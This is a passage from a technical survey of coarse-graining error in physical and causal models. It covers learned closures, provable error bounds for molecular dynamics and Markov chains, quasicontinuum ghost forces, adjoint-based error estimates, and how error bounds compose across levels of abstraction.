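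A modeller can also restore some of the missing state. With $k = 1$ and $y(0) = 0$, $x$ falls from 1 to 0.46 after one unit of time and to 0.29 after two, whereas applying the one-unit rule twice would give 0.46², or 0.21. According to *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026), such mismatches are enough to construct the smallest hidden linear state that closes the coarse model again. Here that state is a single variable, but a nonlinear system may need more than a finite linear state.

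The hidden state $y$ can be recovered from the history of the measured variable $x$, because $y = x' + x$. However, calculating $x'$ from measurements amplifies their errors, so a computer may not be able to recover the hidden state stably even when the history contains enough information to determine it. *Exact Finite-Horizon Memory, Conditioning, and Dissipative Decay in Coarse Upwind Finite-Volume Prediction* (2026) separates the question of how much history is needed from whether the recovery is stable, using a simple transport problem where the exact amount is known.

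### The pump's memory

The pump's single failure rate of 0.01 is also a closure. It assumes that the share of cracked pumps among the working ones has already settled at one in ten. In a batch that starts sound, that share after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{1-r}{10-r}, \qquad r = \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^n,$$

and the failure rate in the next step is a tenth of it. The rate climbs from 0 in the first step to 0.006 in the tenth and 0.0099 in the fiftieth, as the influence of the sound start fades.

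Faster failures would not make this closure accurate. If a cracked pump failed with probability 0.5 per step, the mix would settle within a few weeks, but a pump that was cracked at the start would be even more certain to fail. In the $x$–$y$ system, a fast $y$ influences $x$ only briefly and shifts it slightly, but a brief influence can be enough to cause an irreversible harm. Averaging over a fast hidden variable is safe only if the variable moves back and forth many times before the harm can happen, and a pump's condition does not do this because cracks do not heal.

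### One coarse state, several futures

*Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Bonev and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Beyond Closure Models*) gives a general argument against closures. Several fine states share one coarse state but make it evolve differently. A closure that assigns a single correction to each coarse state must therefore be wrong for some of those fine states, however large the neural network that computes it. A network trained by least squares learns the average correction, which may not be right for any of them.

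A model of a clock's pendulum might keep its angle and discard its velocity. In each full swing, the pendulum passes a given angle once to the left and once to the right at about the same speed, so its average velocity there is about zero. A closure that predicts this average velocity would keep a pendulum that starts at five degrees from moving.

In *Approaching the optimal closure*, Agdestein and Sanderse (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to predict the sub-filter stress at a point in simulated turbulence from the velocity gradient there. All three had errors of 44–45%. Agdestein and Sanderse then estimated the best possible prediction from the gradient alone by grouping points with similar gradients and averaging the true stress within each group. That prediction had an error of 43.9%, and one network came close to it with about 120 parameters, so extra capacity could hardly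 help. A closure that also used neighbouring points might do better.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that neither history nor randomness solves the problem. History can help, since two successive angles would reveal which way the pendulum is moving. Wang and colleagues accept that history can suffice in systems with finitely many variables, but they prove that an error remains in general for fields such as a fluid's velocity. They also show that the best closure for long-run statistics is deterministic rather than random. It gives each coarse state the average rate of change over the fine states it represents, weighted by how often the system visits them.

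Learning that average takes a lot of data. With $N$ snapshots of the fine system, the closure's error shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that the system's long-run behaviour occupies. If $d$ is 10, halving this lower bound takes 4,096 times as many snapshots, and for turbulence $d$ is usually much larger. Averaging a statistic directly over the snapshots takes only four times as many to halve the error, so there is no reason to learn a closure just to estimate that statistic.

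They propose training a network on fine states to predict the system a moment later, then running it on a coarse grid. In a test on two-dimensional turbulence with very little fine data, the average error in the energy at each scale was 14% for their method, 186% for a learned closure, and 140% with no closure. A classical closure, which needs no training, had an error of 17%, so scarce data explains much of the learned closure's error. On a coarse grid, their network also predicts only one future for each coarse state, so it cannot resolve the ambiguity in individual predictions. The method's theoretical guarantee concerns long-run statistics, assumes a particular kind of chaos, and establishes that a small enough training error exists without giving its size.

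### Random and learned closures

A random closure draws its correction from a probability distribution that depends on the coarse state. Repeated runs then spread out, as the fine system's possible futures do.

Brolly (2026), in *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures*, proves why deterministic training tends to fail in chaotic systems. At long lead times, the forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the long-run average, just as 0 is the best single guess for a quantity equally likely to be +1 or −1. Minimising this error over long trajectories therefore pushes a closure towards smooth, average states and suppresses natural variation. Scoring the whole forecast distribution removes this pressure.

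Brolly tested the idea on an idealised model of large-scale flow in the atmosphere and ocean, using 100 simulated years for training and another 100 for evaluation. The mean squared error in the logarithm of the energy at each scale was 0.229 without a closure, 0.056 with the best deterministic closure and 0.0037 with the best random one, which correspond to typical errors of about 60%, 27% and 6% in the energy itself. Closures, including random ones, became unstable when trained on very short stretches.

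This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that randomness cannot help, but the pendulum example suggests why both results can hold. If many copies of the pendulum start with the right mix of angles, the motionless closure preserves that mix forever, so it is ideal in their sense, although no copy ever moves. A closure can therefore preserve the right long-run distribution and still be useless for running a simulation. However, Brolly had a century of fine-model data, and Wang and colleagues say a closure should avoid needing such data.

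For safety, the spread of possible outcomes may matter more than the average. Freitas and colleagues studied this spread in a shell model, a simplified version of turbulence with one variable for each size of eddy. They ran 1,024 simulations from each of 256 starting states. In the full model, microscopic noise affected even the largest eddies within about the time such an eddy takes to turn over. With a deterministic closure, small differences between the starting states grew much too slowly. Adding noise to the same closure made the spread nearly correct, with a modest delay. An engineer who used the deterministic closure could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a rare event.

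Other recent work makes learned closures easier to train or more accurate over long simulations. *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (Dong, Yang and Wu, 2026) trains a random closure by comparing the coarse model's trajectories with recordings of the coarse variables. This requires no examples of the missing term, and new measurements can correct the closure during a simulation. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) gives the closure a learned memory. On a standard test equation, its errors stayed about the same when the simulation ran for twice the training period, while those of an older type of network grew.

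Accuracy on one flow may not carry over to another. Agdestein and Sanderse's networks typically removed energy from the large eddies at about 1.3 to 1.4 times the correct rate on turbulence like their training data, and at about twice the correct rate on a decaying vortex. Giving the networks a measure of how turbulent the flow was lowered the rate on the vortex to about 1.75 to 1.8 times the correct one, but increased the error when the flow was averaged over larger regions.

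### Which closures have an error bound?

Most learned closures have no error bound. A random closure's spread is estimated from data and can be too narrow in conditions the data did not cover. Brolly proves that the training score favours the right long-run distribution, but does not bound how far a trained closure can be from it. *Neural equilibria for long-term prediction of nonlinear conservation laws* (2025) proves a local result about entropy for its learned closure and cautions that this does not establish long-term stability.

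*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) describes computable worst-case error bounds for neural networks that solve differential equations. These bounds limit only the error in solving a given equation, so if the equation contains a poor closure, the network may have a small certified error and still mispredict the real system.

Some theorems do address the closure itself. *Verifiability of the Data-Driven Variational Multiscale Reduced Order Model* (2021) calls a closure verifiable if its own error limits the error of the resulting simulation, and proves this for one data-driven closure. Reyes and colleagues proved it for two closures that add viscosity, and knew of no other case besides the 2021 one. Their bound has the form

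$$\text{simulation error} \le C \times \text{closure error},$$

but they do not calculate the constant $C$. The "true solution" in the theorem is also a larger reduced model, not the full fluid equations.

*Error Analysis of Generalized Langevin Equations with Approximated Memory Kernels* (Lang and Lu, 2025) proves a stronger result for a particle whose equation of motion includes a memory. If an approximate memory function replaces the true one, the error in the particle's path stays bounded for all time and is proportional to the error in that function. The proof requires a bowl-shaped energy landscape, so that nearby paths converge, and a memory that fades fast enough. It also assumes that the noise is unrelated to the memory, although the two are linked in a physical system at thermal equilibrium.

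Without such a theorem, an engineer could treat the missing term as an unknown disturbance, as in *Neural Abstractions*, and prove safety for every value it might take. That requires a proved maximum for the term, and the 43.9% from turbulence can't serve as one because it is an average. Some methods avoid the problem by bounding a safety quantity without a closure.

The memory is sometimes easier to bound than to calculate. *On the estimation of the Mori-Zwanzig memory integral* (Zhu, Dominy and Venturi, 2017) derives computable upper bounds on the memory's size and error bounds for closures that keep only the recent past. For molecules moving in a high-friction fluid, *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2018) applies an earlier theorem that bounds the error from dropping both the memory and the random force. It also gives an example in which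 a crude approximation of the memory produces qualitatively different motion, so including some memory is not necessarily better than including none.

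## What error bounds can be proved for one step of coarse-graining?

A margin for the link error has to be a number, and many theorems about coarse-graining do not supply one. Take the earlier system in which a variable $x$ decays while a hidden variable $y$ adjusts about $k$ times as fast. The closure predicts a decay rate of $1 - 0.5/k$, and all three of these statements about its error are true:

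- The error tends to zero as $k$ grows. This limit gives no information about $k = 10$.
- The error is at most $C/k^2$ for some constant $C$. Doubling $k$ therefore divides the bound by four, but $C$ might be 0.6 or six million.
- The error is at most $0.6/k^2$ whenever $k$ is at least 1. For $k = 10$ the bound is 0.006, and the true error is 0.005.

Only a bound like the last one can enter a safety proof. The other two can still tell a modeller which variables to keep.

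### Molecules with fast hidden variables

Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, proved a bound for a standard model of molecules, overdamped Langevin dynamics. It describes atoms in surroundings so thick that they lose their momentum at once:

$$dX_t = -\nabla V(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dW_t.$$

Here $V$ is the potential energy, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $W_t$ is random jostling. The coarse model keeps one quantity, such as an angle in a protein. The closure replaces the true force on that quantity with its average over all hidden configurations, weighted by their probability in thermal equilibrium.

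The theorem measures the error by the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$, which is zero if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $Q$ becomes a worse stand-in for $P$. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence of the whole system's distribution at time $t$ from thermal equilibrium. If the kept quantity is one of the coordinates and both models start with the same distribution for it, then at every time $t$

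$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{true}_t \,|\, \text{coarse}_t) \;\le\; \frac{\beta^2 \kappa^2}{4\rho^2}\,(D_0 - D_t).$$

The log-Sobolev constant $\rho$ measures how fast the hidden variables reach equilibrium while the kept variable is held fixed. The constant $\kappa$ is the greatest rate at which the force on the kept variable changes as the hidden variables move. The bound is therefore small if the hidden variables reach equilibrium quickly and are weakly coupled to the kept variable. If the kept variable is a nonlinear function of the coordinates, the bound has another term, $\lambda$, which measures how much that function's rate of change varies among fine states with the same coarse state.

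The proof tracks the error in the average force, which is at most $\kappa$ times the distance between the hidden variables' actual distribution and equilibrium. The log-Sobolev inequality bounds this distance in terms of $1/\rho$ and how fast the whole system is approaching equilibrium. Because the whole system starts at a distance $D_0$ from equilibrium and can get closer by at most that amount, the accumulated error stays bounded. Legoll and Lelièvre also prove that the difference between the two models eventually vanishes, because both settle into the same equilibrium.

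The constants are easy to calculate for some systems, such as one with energy $V = x^2/2 - xy + 5y^2$ in which $y$ is hidden. The curvature in the $y$ direction is 10, so $\rho = 10\beta$. The force on $x$ changes by one unit for each unit of $y$, so $\kappa = 1$, and the factor in the theorem is 1/400 at any temperature. Suppose the system starts in equilibrium except that $y$ is shifted two standard deviations from its usual position for the given $x$. Then $D_0 = 2$, and the KL divergence never exceeds 0.005.

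The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event, is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Here that bound is five percentage points, while solving both models exactly gives a distance of 1.9 points. The bound is less than three times the true value, which is good enough for a limit of 40% on pump failures but not for a limit of one in a million.

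Useful error bounds are harder to get for real molecules. If the hidden energy is bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $c$ everywhere, then $\rho \ge \beta c$. But if the hidden variables have energy barriers of their own, $\rho$ shrinks exponentially with their height. And because $\kappa$ is a maximum over all configurations, it can be infinite for atoms whose repulsion grows without limit as they approach each other.

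### Choosing what to keep

The theorem can help choose a coarse-graining map even without values for its constants. Chemical bonds are stiff, so a molecule tends to stay in a narrow valley of low energy. Legoll and Lelièvre give a rough argument that if the kept quantity does not change as the molecule moves across the valley, the bound scales as $\varepsilon^2$, where the stiffness parameter $\varepsilon$ is smaller for steeper valley walls. If the quantity does change, the bound may not shrink as the walls get steeper.

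They tested this on a two-variable energy with two wells joined by a curved valley. They simulated 15,000 departures from one well and measured how long the system had stayed there. When the coarse model kept $x$, the average stay was 24.4 time units, compared with 31.6 in the full model. When it kept $x e^{-2y}$, which stays constant across the valley, the average was 32.7 in the coarse model and 32.5 in the full one, a difference within the sampling error.

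Sule, Mehta and Cameron (2025), in *Learning collective variables that preserve transition rates*, applied the same condition to butane, a molecule of 14 atoms. They trained a neural network to find a suitable quantity and compared the rate at which the molecule changes shape in the two models. The error was about 10% with the learned quantity and 24% with the angle that chemists usually choose. These errors were measured on one molecule and do not establish a bound. They also found that an accurate description needed the positions of the hydrogen atoms, which practitioners commonly discard.

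One result about transition rates needs no constants. *Optimal reaction coordinates and kinetic rates from the projected dynamics* (2023) cites a proof by Zhang and colleagues that the full system's transition rate never exceeds the rate in a coarse model of this kind. The short stay of 24.4 fits this pattern. If the transition is the harm, the coarse model never underestimates its rate, provided that the model's average forces are exact. However, the rate is a long-run average, and as with the pump, even a correct average can hide the danger to a system that starts in a bad state.

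### How far computable constants reach

Many safety models are Markov chains with finitely many states. For these, Hilder, van Meurs and Sharma (2026), in *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains*, supply an explicit lower limit on the constant that plays the role of $\rho$. For each group of merged states, let $g$ be the spectral gap, a mixing rate that a computer can calculate from the transition rates, and let $p$ be the smallest long-run share of any state within the group. The limit is the smallest value of

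$$\frac{g}{2 + \log(1/p)}$$

over all the groups. Earlier work had simply assumed that such a constant existed.

The theorem requires that the system can get from every state to every other, so it does not cover a pump that stays failed. If crews replace failed pumps and we treat the weekly probabilities as continuous rates, then $g$ is 0.055 per week and $p$ is 1/11 for the merged state "working", and the formula gives 0.0125 per week. The error bound divides a constant $C$ by this number. $C$ depends on the transition rates, the number of states, the starting distribution and the horizon, but the theorem as stated does not specify it, and so gives no value for the link error.

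*Time-Uniform Error Bound for Temporal Coarse Graining in Markovian Open Quantum Systems* (2026) studies a quantum system in contact with its surroundings. It proves that averaging the system's equation over short times causes only a small error, however long the system runs. But the constants in the bound may depend on the dimension of the system's state space, so the bound does not apply as it stands to systems of many particles. Haesaert and colleagues' method for building heating, by contrast, gave a number for every term, but their office model had only five variables.

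### From single moments to whole histories

Legoll and Lelièvre's theorem compares the two models at one moment at a time. A safety guarantee concerns harm at any moment before the horizon, which depends on the whole path. If a failed machine stays failed, its final state shows whether it ever failed, so comparing the models at the end would be enough. But the theorem assumes that the system can always return to earlier states, so it does not cover permanent failures.

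Legoll, Lelièvre and Olla (2016), in *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics*, compare whole paths. They run the full and coarse models with the same random jostling and prove that, up to a time $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le T} |\text{true path} - \text{coarse path}|\Big] \le C\sqrt{\beta}\,\frac{\kappa}{\rho}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a root-mean-square coupling instead of a maximum, so it can be finite even if atoms repel each other without limit. The system must start in equilibrium or not too far from it. The theorem establishes only that $C$ exists and depends on $T$, the temperature and the average force. If the value of $C$ were known, the result would provide what Haesaert and colleagues' method requires, because the chance that the paths ever differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most the right-hand side divided by $\epsilon$.

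Other work relaxes the assumptions about the system. *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics* (Duong, Lamacz and colleagues, 2017) allows several kept variables and atoms with momentum. When the atoms have momentum, the kept variables must be linear functions of the positions (plus constants), and the bound on the KL divergence grows in proportion to time. *Effective dynamics for non-reversible stochastic differential equations* (2018) studies path errors for systems whose forces do not come from an energy.

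For Markov chains, the divergence between whole paths has an exact formula. Katsoulakis and Plecháč (2013), in *Information-theoretic tools for parametrized coarse-graining of non-equilibrium extended systems*, consider two chains that have settled into their long-run distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$. If the transition probabilities are $p$ in the true chain and $q$ in the approximate one, the divergence over $T$ steps is

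$$T h + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,|\,\nu), \qquad h = \sum_{\sigma} \mu(\sigma) \sum_{\sigma'} p(\sigma,\sigma') \log \frac{p(\sigma,\sigma')}{q(\sigma,\sigma')}.$$

It therefore grows in proportion to time, because each step gives an observer a fresh chance to tell the models apart.

Suppose a machine stalls with probability 0.02 each week, independently of other weeks, while the probability in the coarse model is 0.01. The weekly divergence $h$ is then 0.0039. Over 50 weeks the divergence is about 0.2, so the probability of any event can differ by at most 31 percentage points. The probability of at least one stall actually differs by 24 points. After about 510 weeks, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer restricts the difference.

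One can calculate $h$ exactly for a small chain. For a large system, Katsoulakis and Plecháč estimate it by averaging over a simulation, which leaves a sampling error. They also have to convert the coarse model back into a fine one, since the formula compares chains on the same states. The simplest way is to spread the probability of each coarse state evenly over the fine states it represents. The result is an upper limit on the divergence between the coarse paths, but it also includes the effect of lost detail that may have no bearing on safety. Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2019), in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy*, instead tailor the divergence to a chosen quantity. Their bounds cover hitting times, such as the time until a machine first fails, and are tighter for long-run averages.

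### Where atoms meet a continuum

Engineers sometimes use a fine model in one place and a coarse model around it. For a crack in a crystal, the quasicontinuum method tracks every atom near the crack and treats the rest as a continuous elastic material. Even when both models are accurate in their own regions, errors can arise where they meet.

Dobson and Luskin (2008) analysed this error for a line of atoms in *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*. Each atom interacts with its nearest neighbours and with the atoms two places away. The continuum model replaces each of the longer interactions with an approximation that is exact if all the gaps between atoms are equal.

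In an evenly stretched chain, the forces on every atom should cancel. The coupled model gives the chain the right total energy, but the forces near the interface do not cancel. The model assigns half of each bond's energy to each of its two atoms. When a longer bond crosses the interface, the model computes the fine-side atom's half from the actual distance between the two atoms, and the coarse-side atom's half from the gaps next to that atom. Both halves are correct while the chain is evenly stretched, but they change differently when an atom moves. This produces spurious "ghost forces" of equal size on four atoms at each interface, two in one direction and two in the other.

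Dobson and Luskin proved how the resulting error depends on $h$, the spacing between atoms as a fraction of a fixed length of material. Strain here means the relative change in the gap between neighbouring atoms.

| Error | Bound | Effect of making $h$ 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in an atom's position | $Ch$ | Bound 100 times smaller |
| Average error in strain | $Ch$ | Bound 100 times smaller |
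| Root-mean-square error in strain | $C\sqrt{h}$ | Bound 10 times smaller |
| Largest error in strain | $C$ | No change |

The ghost forces stretch or compress a few gaps by an amount that does not depend on $h$. As $h$ shrinks, those gaps occupy less of the material, so the average error falls but the largest error does not. An engineer calculating how far a beam bends could ignore the error. But it could determine whether the model predicts that a bond beside the interface breaks, since that depends on the largest strain.

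The error in strain also fades quickly with distance. It drops to order $h$ within two atoms on the coarse side and falls by a constant factor with each atom on the fine side. By Dobson and Luskin's formula, that factor is almost eight if the longer bonds have $-0.1$ times the stiffness of the short ones (the stiffness is negative because the longer bonds are stretched past the point where their pull starts to weaken). The affected layer is wider in two dimensions. *On the effect of ghost force in the quasicontinuum method* (2012) gives its width as order $\sqrt{h}$, or about 100 atoms for $h = 0.0001$, though *Ghost Force Influence of a Quasicontinuum Method in Two Dimension* (2012) finds that the error in position remains of order $h$.

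The theorem does not specify $C$, but the proof reduces the error to three linear equations with three unknowns. Anyone who knows the forces between the atoms can solve them to find the error in this simplified chain, where displacements are assumed to be small.

A better coupling removes the ghost forces by treating each longer bond entirely with the fine model or entirely with the continuum approximation. If the bond spans gaps with stretches $r_1$ and $r_2$, its energy is $\phi(r_1 + r_2)$ in the fine model and $\tfrac12\phi(2r_1) + \tfrac12\phi(2r_2)$ in the continuum approximation. When $r_1 = r_2$, the two expressions have the same derivative with respect to each stretch. The two treatments therefore give the same forces in an evenly stretched chain, wherever the switch between them is placed. Some error remains where the strain varies, because the two energies differ there by an amount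 roughly proportional to $(r_1 - r_2)^2$.

### Weighting errors by their effect on one output

Dobson and Luskin cite adaptive algorithms for choosing which parts of a crystal to model atom by atom. Some are goal-oriented, meaning they measure each local error by its effect on one output the engineer cares about.

Two connected tanks, one of them heated, are enough to show the calculation. Suppose their temperatures above the surroundings satisfy

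$$2T_1 - T_2 = 1, \qquad 2T_2 - T_1 = 0,$$

and a rough calculation gives $T_1 = 0.6$ and $T_2 = 0.3$. These values leave the first equation short by 0.1 and satisfy the second. The shortfalls, 0.1 and 0, are the residual. If only $T_2$ matters, the engineer needs to know how strongly a shortfall in each equation affects $T_2$. These weights solve a companion problem, the adjoint problem, and here they are 1/3 and 2/3. The error in $T_2$ is therefore $\tfrac13 \times 0.1 + \tfrac23 \times 0 = 0.033$, which is correct, since the exact $T_2$ is 0.333.

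In general, let the equations be $Au = f$, the output $g \cdot u$ and the approximate solution $\tilde u$. If $z$ solves the adjoint problem $A^{\mathsf T} z = g$, then

$$g \cdot u - g \cdot \tilde u = z \cdot A(u - \tilde u) = z \cdot (f - A\tilde u).$$

The right-hand side does not contain the unknown solution $u$. Engineers can refine the computational mesh where the weighted residual is largest, solve again and repeat. *Quantifying discretization errors for soft-tissue simulation in computer assisted surgery* (2018) uses the same identity for simulated tissue. *Mathematical modeling and numerical multigoal-oriented a posteriori error control and adaptivity* (2024) applies the method to a flow whose density depends on temperature. The adjoint problem is linear even though the flow equations are not, but it is still a partial differential equation that engineers have to solve.

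The identity is exact only with the exact weights. *An MP-DWR method for h-adaptive finite element methods* (2022) notes that these are generally unknown, so a program has to approximate them. The resulting estimate may be smaller than the true error. *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024) describes error estimators as determining the error approximately.

A guaranteed bound also has to cover the error in the weights. Suppose the program finds weights of 0.3 and 0.6 for the tanks. The estimated error in $T_2$ is then 0.03, slightly too low. These weights leave a residual of length 0.1 in the adjoint problem. The smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is 1, so an error in the solution can't be longer than the residual it leaves, and the weights are off by at most 0.1. The estimate is therefore off by at most 0.1 times the length of the original residual, also 0.1, which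 is 0.01. So the true error in $T_2$ lies between 0.02 and 0.04.

The error bound also required a proved limit on how far off the solution can be for a given residual. Such limits exist for many simple linear problems but are much harder to prove for turbulent flow. Outputs that depend nonlinearly on the solution add a further difficulty, which *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* (2025) addresses.

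The same method can measure the error of the model itself. Suppose a finer model of the tanks includes an extra heat loss, so that its second equation is $2.1T_2 - T_1 = 0$. The rough solution leaves residuals of 0.1, from the inaccurate calculation, and −0.03, from the missing heat loss. With the finer model's weights, 0.3125 and 0.625, these contribute 0.031 and −0.019 to the error in $T_2$, which partly cancel to give a total of 0.0125. Solving the coarse equations exactly would remove only the first contribution and increase the size of the total error to 0.021, even though a check on the coarse equations alone would show no error.

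But to find the exact weights, the engineer has to solve an adjoint problem as large as the fine model, the kind of computation coarse-graining was supposed to avoid. The coarse model's weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would give 0.0133 instead of 0.0125. That estimate is close, but proving how close requires a bound on the difference between the two models' weights.

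## How do errors combine across several levels?

In a stack of four levels, the error may be proven small for each of the three links between adjacent levels. A proof at the top level needs a limit on the total error between the top and the bottom. For some ways of measuring error, this total is at most the sum of the errors at the links, but for others, including the KL divergence, it can be large even when the error at every link is small.

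### Two small errors and a large one

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives an example with two air conditioners in a room. It uses causal models, which also predict the effect of an intervention, where someone sets a variable from outside the system. Each air conditioner has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature $n$ also runs from 1 to 100. The probability of temperature $n$ is proportional to $1/n^2$ if both air conditioners are at 100, to $1/n^3$ if only the first is, and to $1/100^n$ if the first is at any other setting.

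One simplification drops the influence of the second air conditioner and averages over its settings. Another then drops the influence of the first air conditioner. If someone sets both air conditioners to 100, the probability of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model, 17% in the intermediate one and 1.2% in the simplest. (The paper gives the last figure as 0.01%, but its definitions lead to 1.2%.) The table compares three measures of the error.

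| Measure | First simplification | Second simplification | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

By KL divergence, both steps look acceptable, yet the total is two and a half times their sum. To see why, let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be the predictions of the original, intermediate and simplest models. Then

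$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,R) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,|\,Q) + \sum P \log \frac{Q}{R}.$$

The last term resembles $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,|\,R)$ but weights each outcome by $P$ instead of $Q$. The simplest model makes temperatures of 3 or more about 90 times less likely than the intermediate model does. Those temperatures have a probability of only 7% in the intermediate model, so the second step's divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,|\,R)$, gives the discrepancy little weight and is only 0.39. They have a probability of 24% in the original model, so the last term is 1.30.

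Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap has no upper limit. However small the two KL divergences are required to be, there are three distributions for which the total is as large as you like. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) bound the excess over the sum by twice the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, multiplied by the largest absolute value of $\log(Q/R)$. In the air-conditioner example, this bound is 2.0 and the actual excess is 0.9. The bound helps only if no outcome is vastly more likely at one level than at the next.

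### Measures that add

An error measure $d$ adds up across levels if it has two properties. Let $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ be the predictions of three levels, starting with the finest, and let $\varphi$ and $\psi$ be the coarse-graining maps from level 1 to 2 and from level 2 to 3. Then

$$d(\psi\varphi P_1, P_3) \le d(\psi\varphi P_1, \psi P_2) + d(\psi P_2, P_3) \le d(\varphi P_1, P_2) + d(\psi P_2, P_3).$$

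The first inequality is the triangle inequality. The second holds if applying the same map to two distributions never moves them further apart. The right-hand side is the sum of the two link errors, and repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of levels.

Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality. It also cannot increase under coarse-graining, because every event that the coarse level can describe is also an event at the fine level. KL divergence cannot increase under coarse-graining either, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The (ε, δ) relations used for noisy systems can also be chained across levels by adding the ε's together and the δ's together.

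Rischel and Weichwald chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, which also has both properties. If a coin toss decides which of two distributions an outcome comes from, the distance is the square root of the information the outcome gives about the toss. They define the error as the largest such distance over all interventions. With natural logarithms, a distance of $d$ means that the probability of any event differs by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$. For the air conditioners, the Jensen–Shannon distances add up to 0.42, which allows a difference of up to 59 percentage points, while the total variation distances add up to the true difference of 38 points. A safety proof can get a tighter bound by using total variation from the start.

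Rischel and Weichwald also suggest treating reality as one more level below the stack. In their thought experiment, one player either performs an intervention on the real system or draws a result from the model, and a second player guesses which. The second player's best possible average score measures the model's error. Once someone has measured this error for a fine model, adding the link error gives an upper limit on the coarse model's error without further experiments. But that limit is only as reliable as the measurement, which would have to cover the worst intervention as well as typical ones.

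Adding the errors from each step may also greatly overstate the total error, because errors can cancel. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) note in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* that if one step changes a mechanism and the next changes it back, the total error is zero. They also note that a model with a single state has no error on the usual measure, since it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

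Stacks that pass results back down need a different error measure. Zennaro and colleagues compare the fine model's prediction with the result of going up a level, running the coarse model and coming down again. On the way down, they spread each coarse state's probability evenly over its fine states. This error is never smaller than the usual one.

They tested the difference on a simulated model of smoking and health that also predicts car accidents. For non-smokers, the full model gave an accident probability of 68%. They then replaced the health part with a coarse version and fed its output back into the rest of the model. The probability fell to 26% when they chose the coarse version to minimise the usual error, and to 43% when they chose it to minimise the round-trip error. So a coarse model that looks accurate at its own level can still cause errors in a finer model that uses its output.

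### Matching interventions

One coarse action can correspond to many fine ones. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of setting a room's temperature. A heater with a fan warms the room fairly evenly, but overheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average. A coarse model that represents only the average temperature may be accurate when the room is heated evenly but badly wrong when it isn't.

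In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues proposed the causal abstraction error, which averages the difference between two models over a chosen mix of interventions. They prove that when the difference is total variation distance, the error across three levels is at most the sum of the errors of the two links between them. The error therefore grows at most linearly with the number of links, provided that the interventions match across levels.

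For actions chosen at the top level, matching requires two things. Translating them to the middle level must produce the same mix of actions that was used to measure the lower link. Translating them to the bottom level through the middle level must also produce the same mix of actions as translating them directly.

Suppose the middle level has 1,000 possible actions, and the lower link is exact for 999 of them and completely wrong for one. If all actions are weighted equally, its average error is 0.001. But if the top-level plan always translates into the one bad action, the total error can be 1 even if the upper link is perfect, because the average was computed for a different mix of actions.

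A worst-case error does not depend on how often each action occurs, so Rischel and Weichwald's result needs no such condition on frequencies. However, the worst case is harder to find by testing. If two models disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs, a tester who samples at random needs about $3/p$ tests for a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement, or about three million tests if the models disagree on one input in a million. In an experiment with small neural networks compiled from a known program, Méloux and colleagues confirmed that the number of tests grows in proportion to $1/p$.

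Accuracy along each step of a causal chain doesn't guarantee accuracy along the whole chain either. Zennaro and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which a cause affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, but the coarse model omits the direct effect. A power plant could have the same structure. Suppose a storm always stops the main cooling pump and also disables the backup, and the plant overheats only if both are out. The probability of a storm in the period is 1%.

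If an engineer switches off the main pump as a test, the plant overheats only if there is also a storm, which has a probability of 1%. Suppose that in a coarse model, a storm stops the pump, and a stopped pump leads to overheating with probability 1%. Both statements are exactly right as predictions about interventions. But when there is a storm, the coarse model predicts a 1% chance of overheating, while the true chance is 100%.

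Their other counterexample concerns joint interventions. For example, if either of two pumps can cool a plant alone, a model in which the plant never overheats passes tests that switch off one pump at a time and fails only when both are off.

The link error therefore has to cover many combinations of causes and effects. A coarse model with 10 variables has 57,002 ways to choose one group of variables to set and a separate group to observe, and a model with 20 has about 3.5 billion. Zennaro and colleagues reduce the number by using the causal structure, for example by checking each variable only against its direct causes, but their counterexamples show that the full error can't be built from such checks. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter form of exact abstraction, in which the two models' individual mechanisms must correspond as well as their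 results for particular queries. For inexact models, it refers to Rischel and Weichwald's work on how error bounds compose.

### When one level magnifies the error of another

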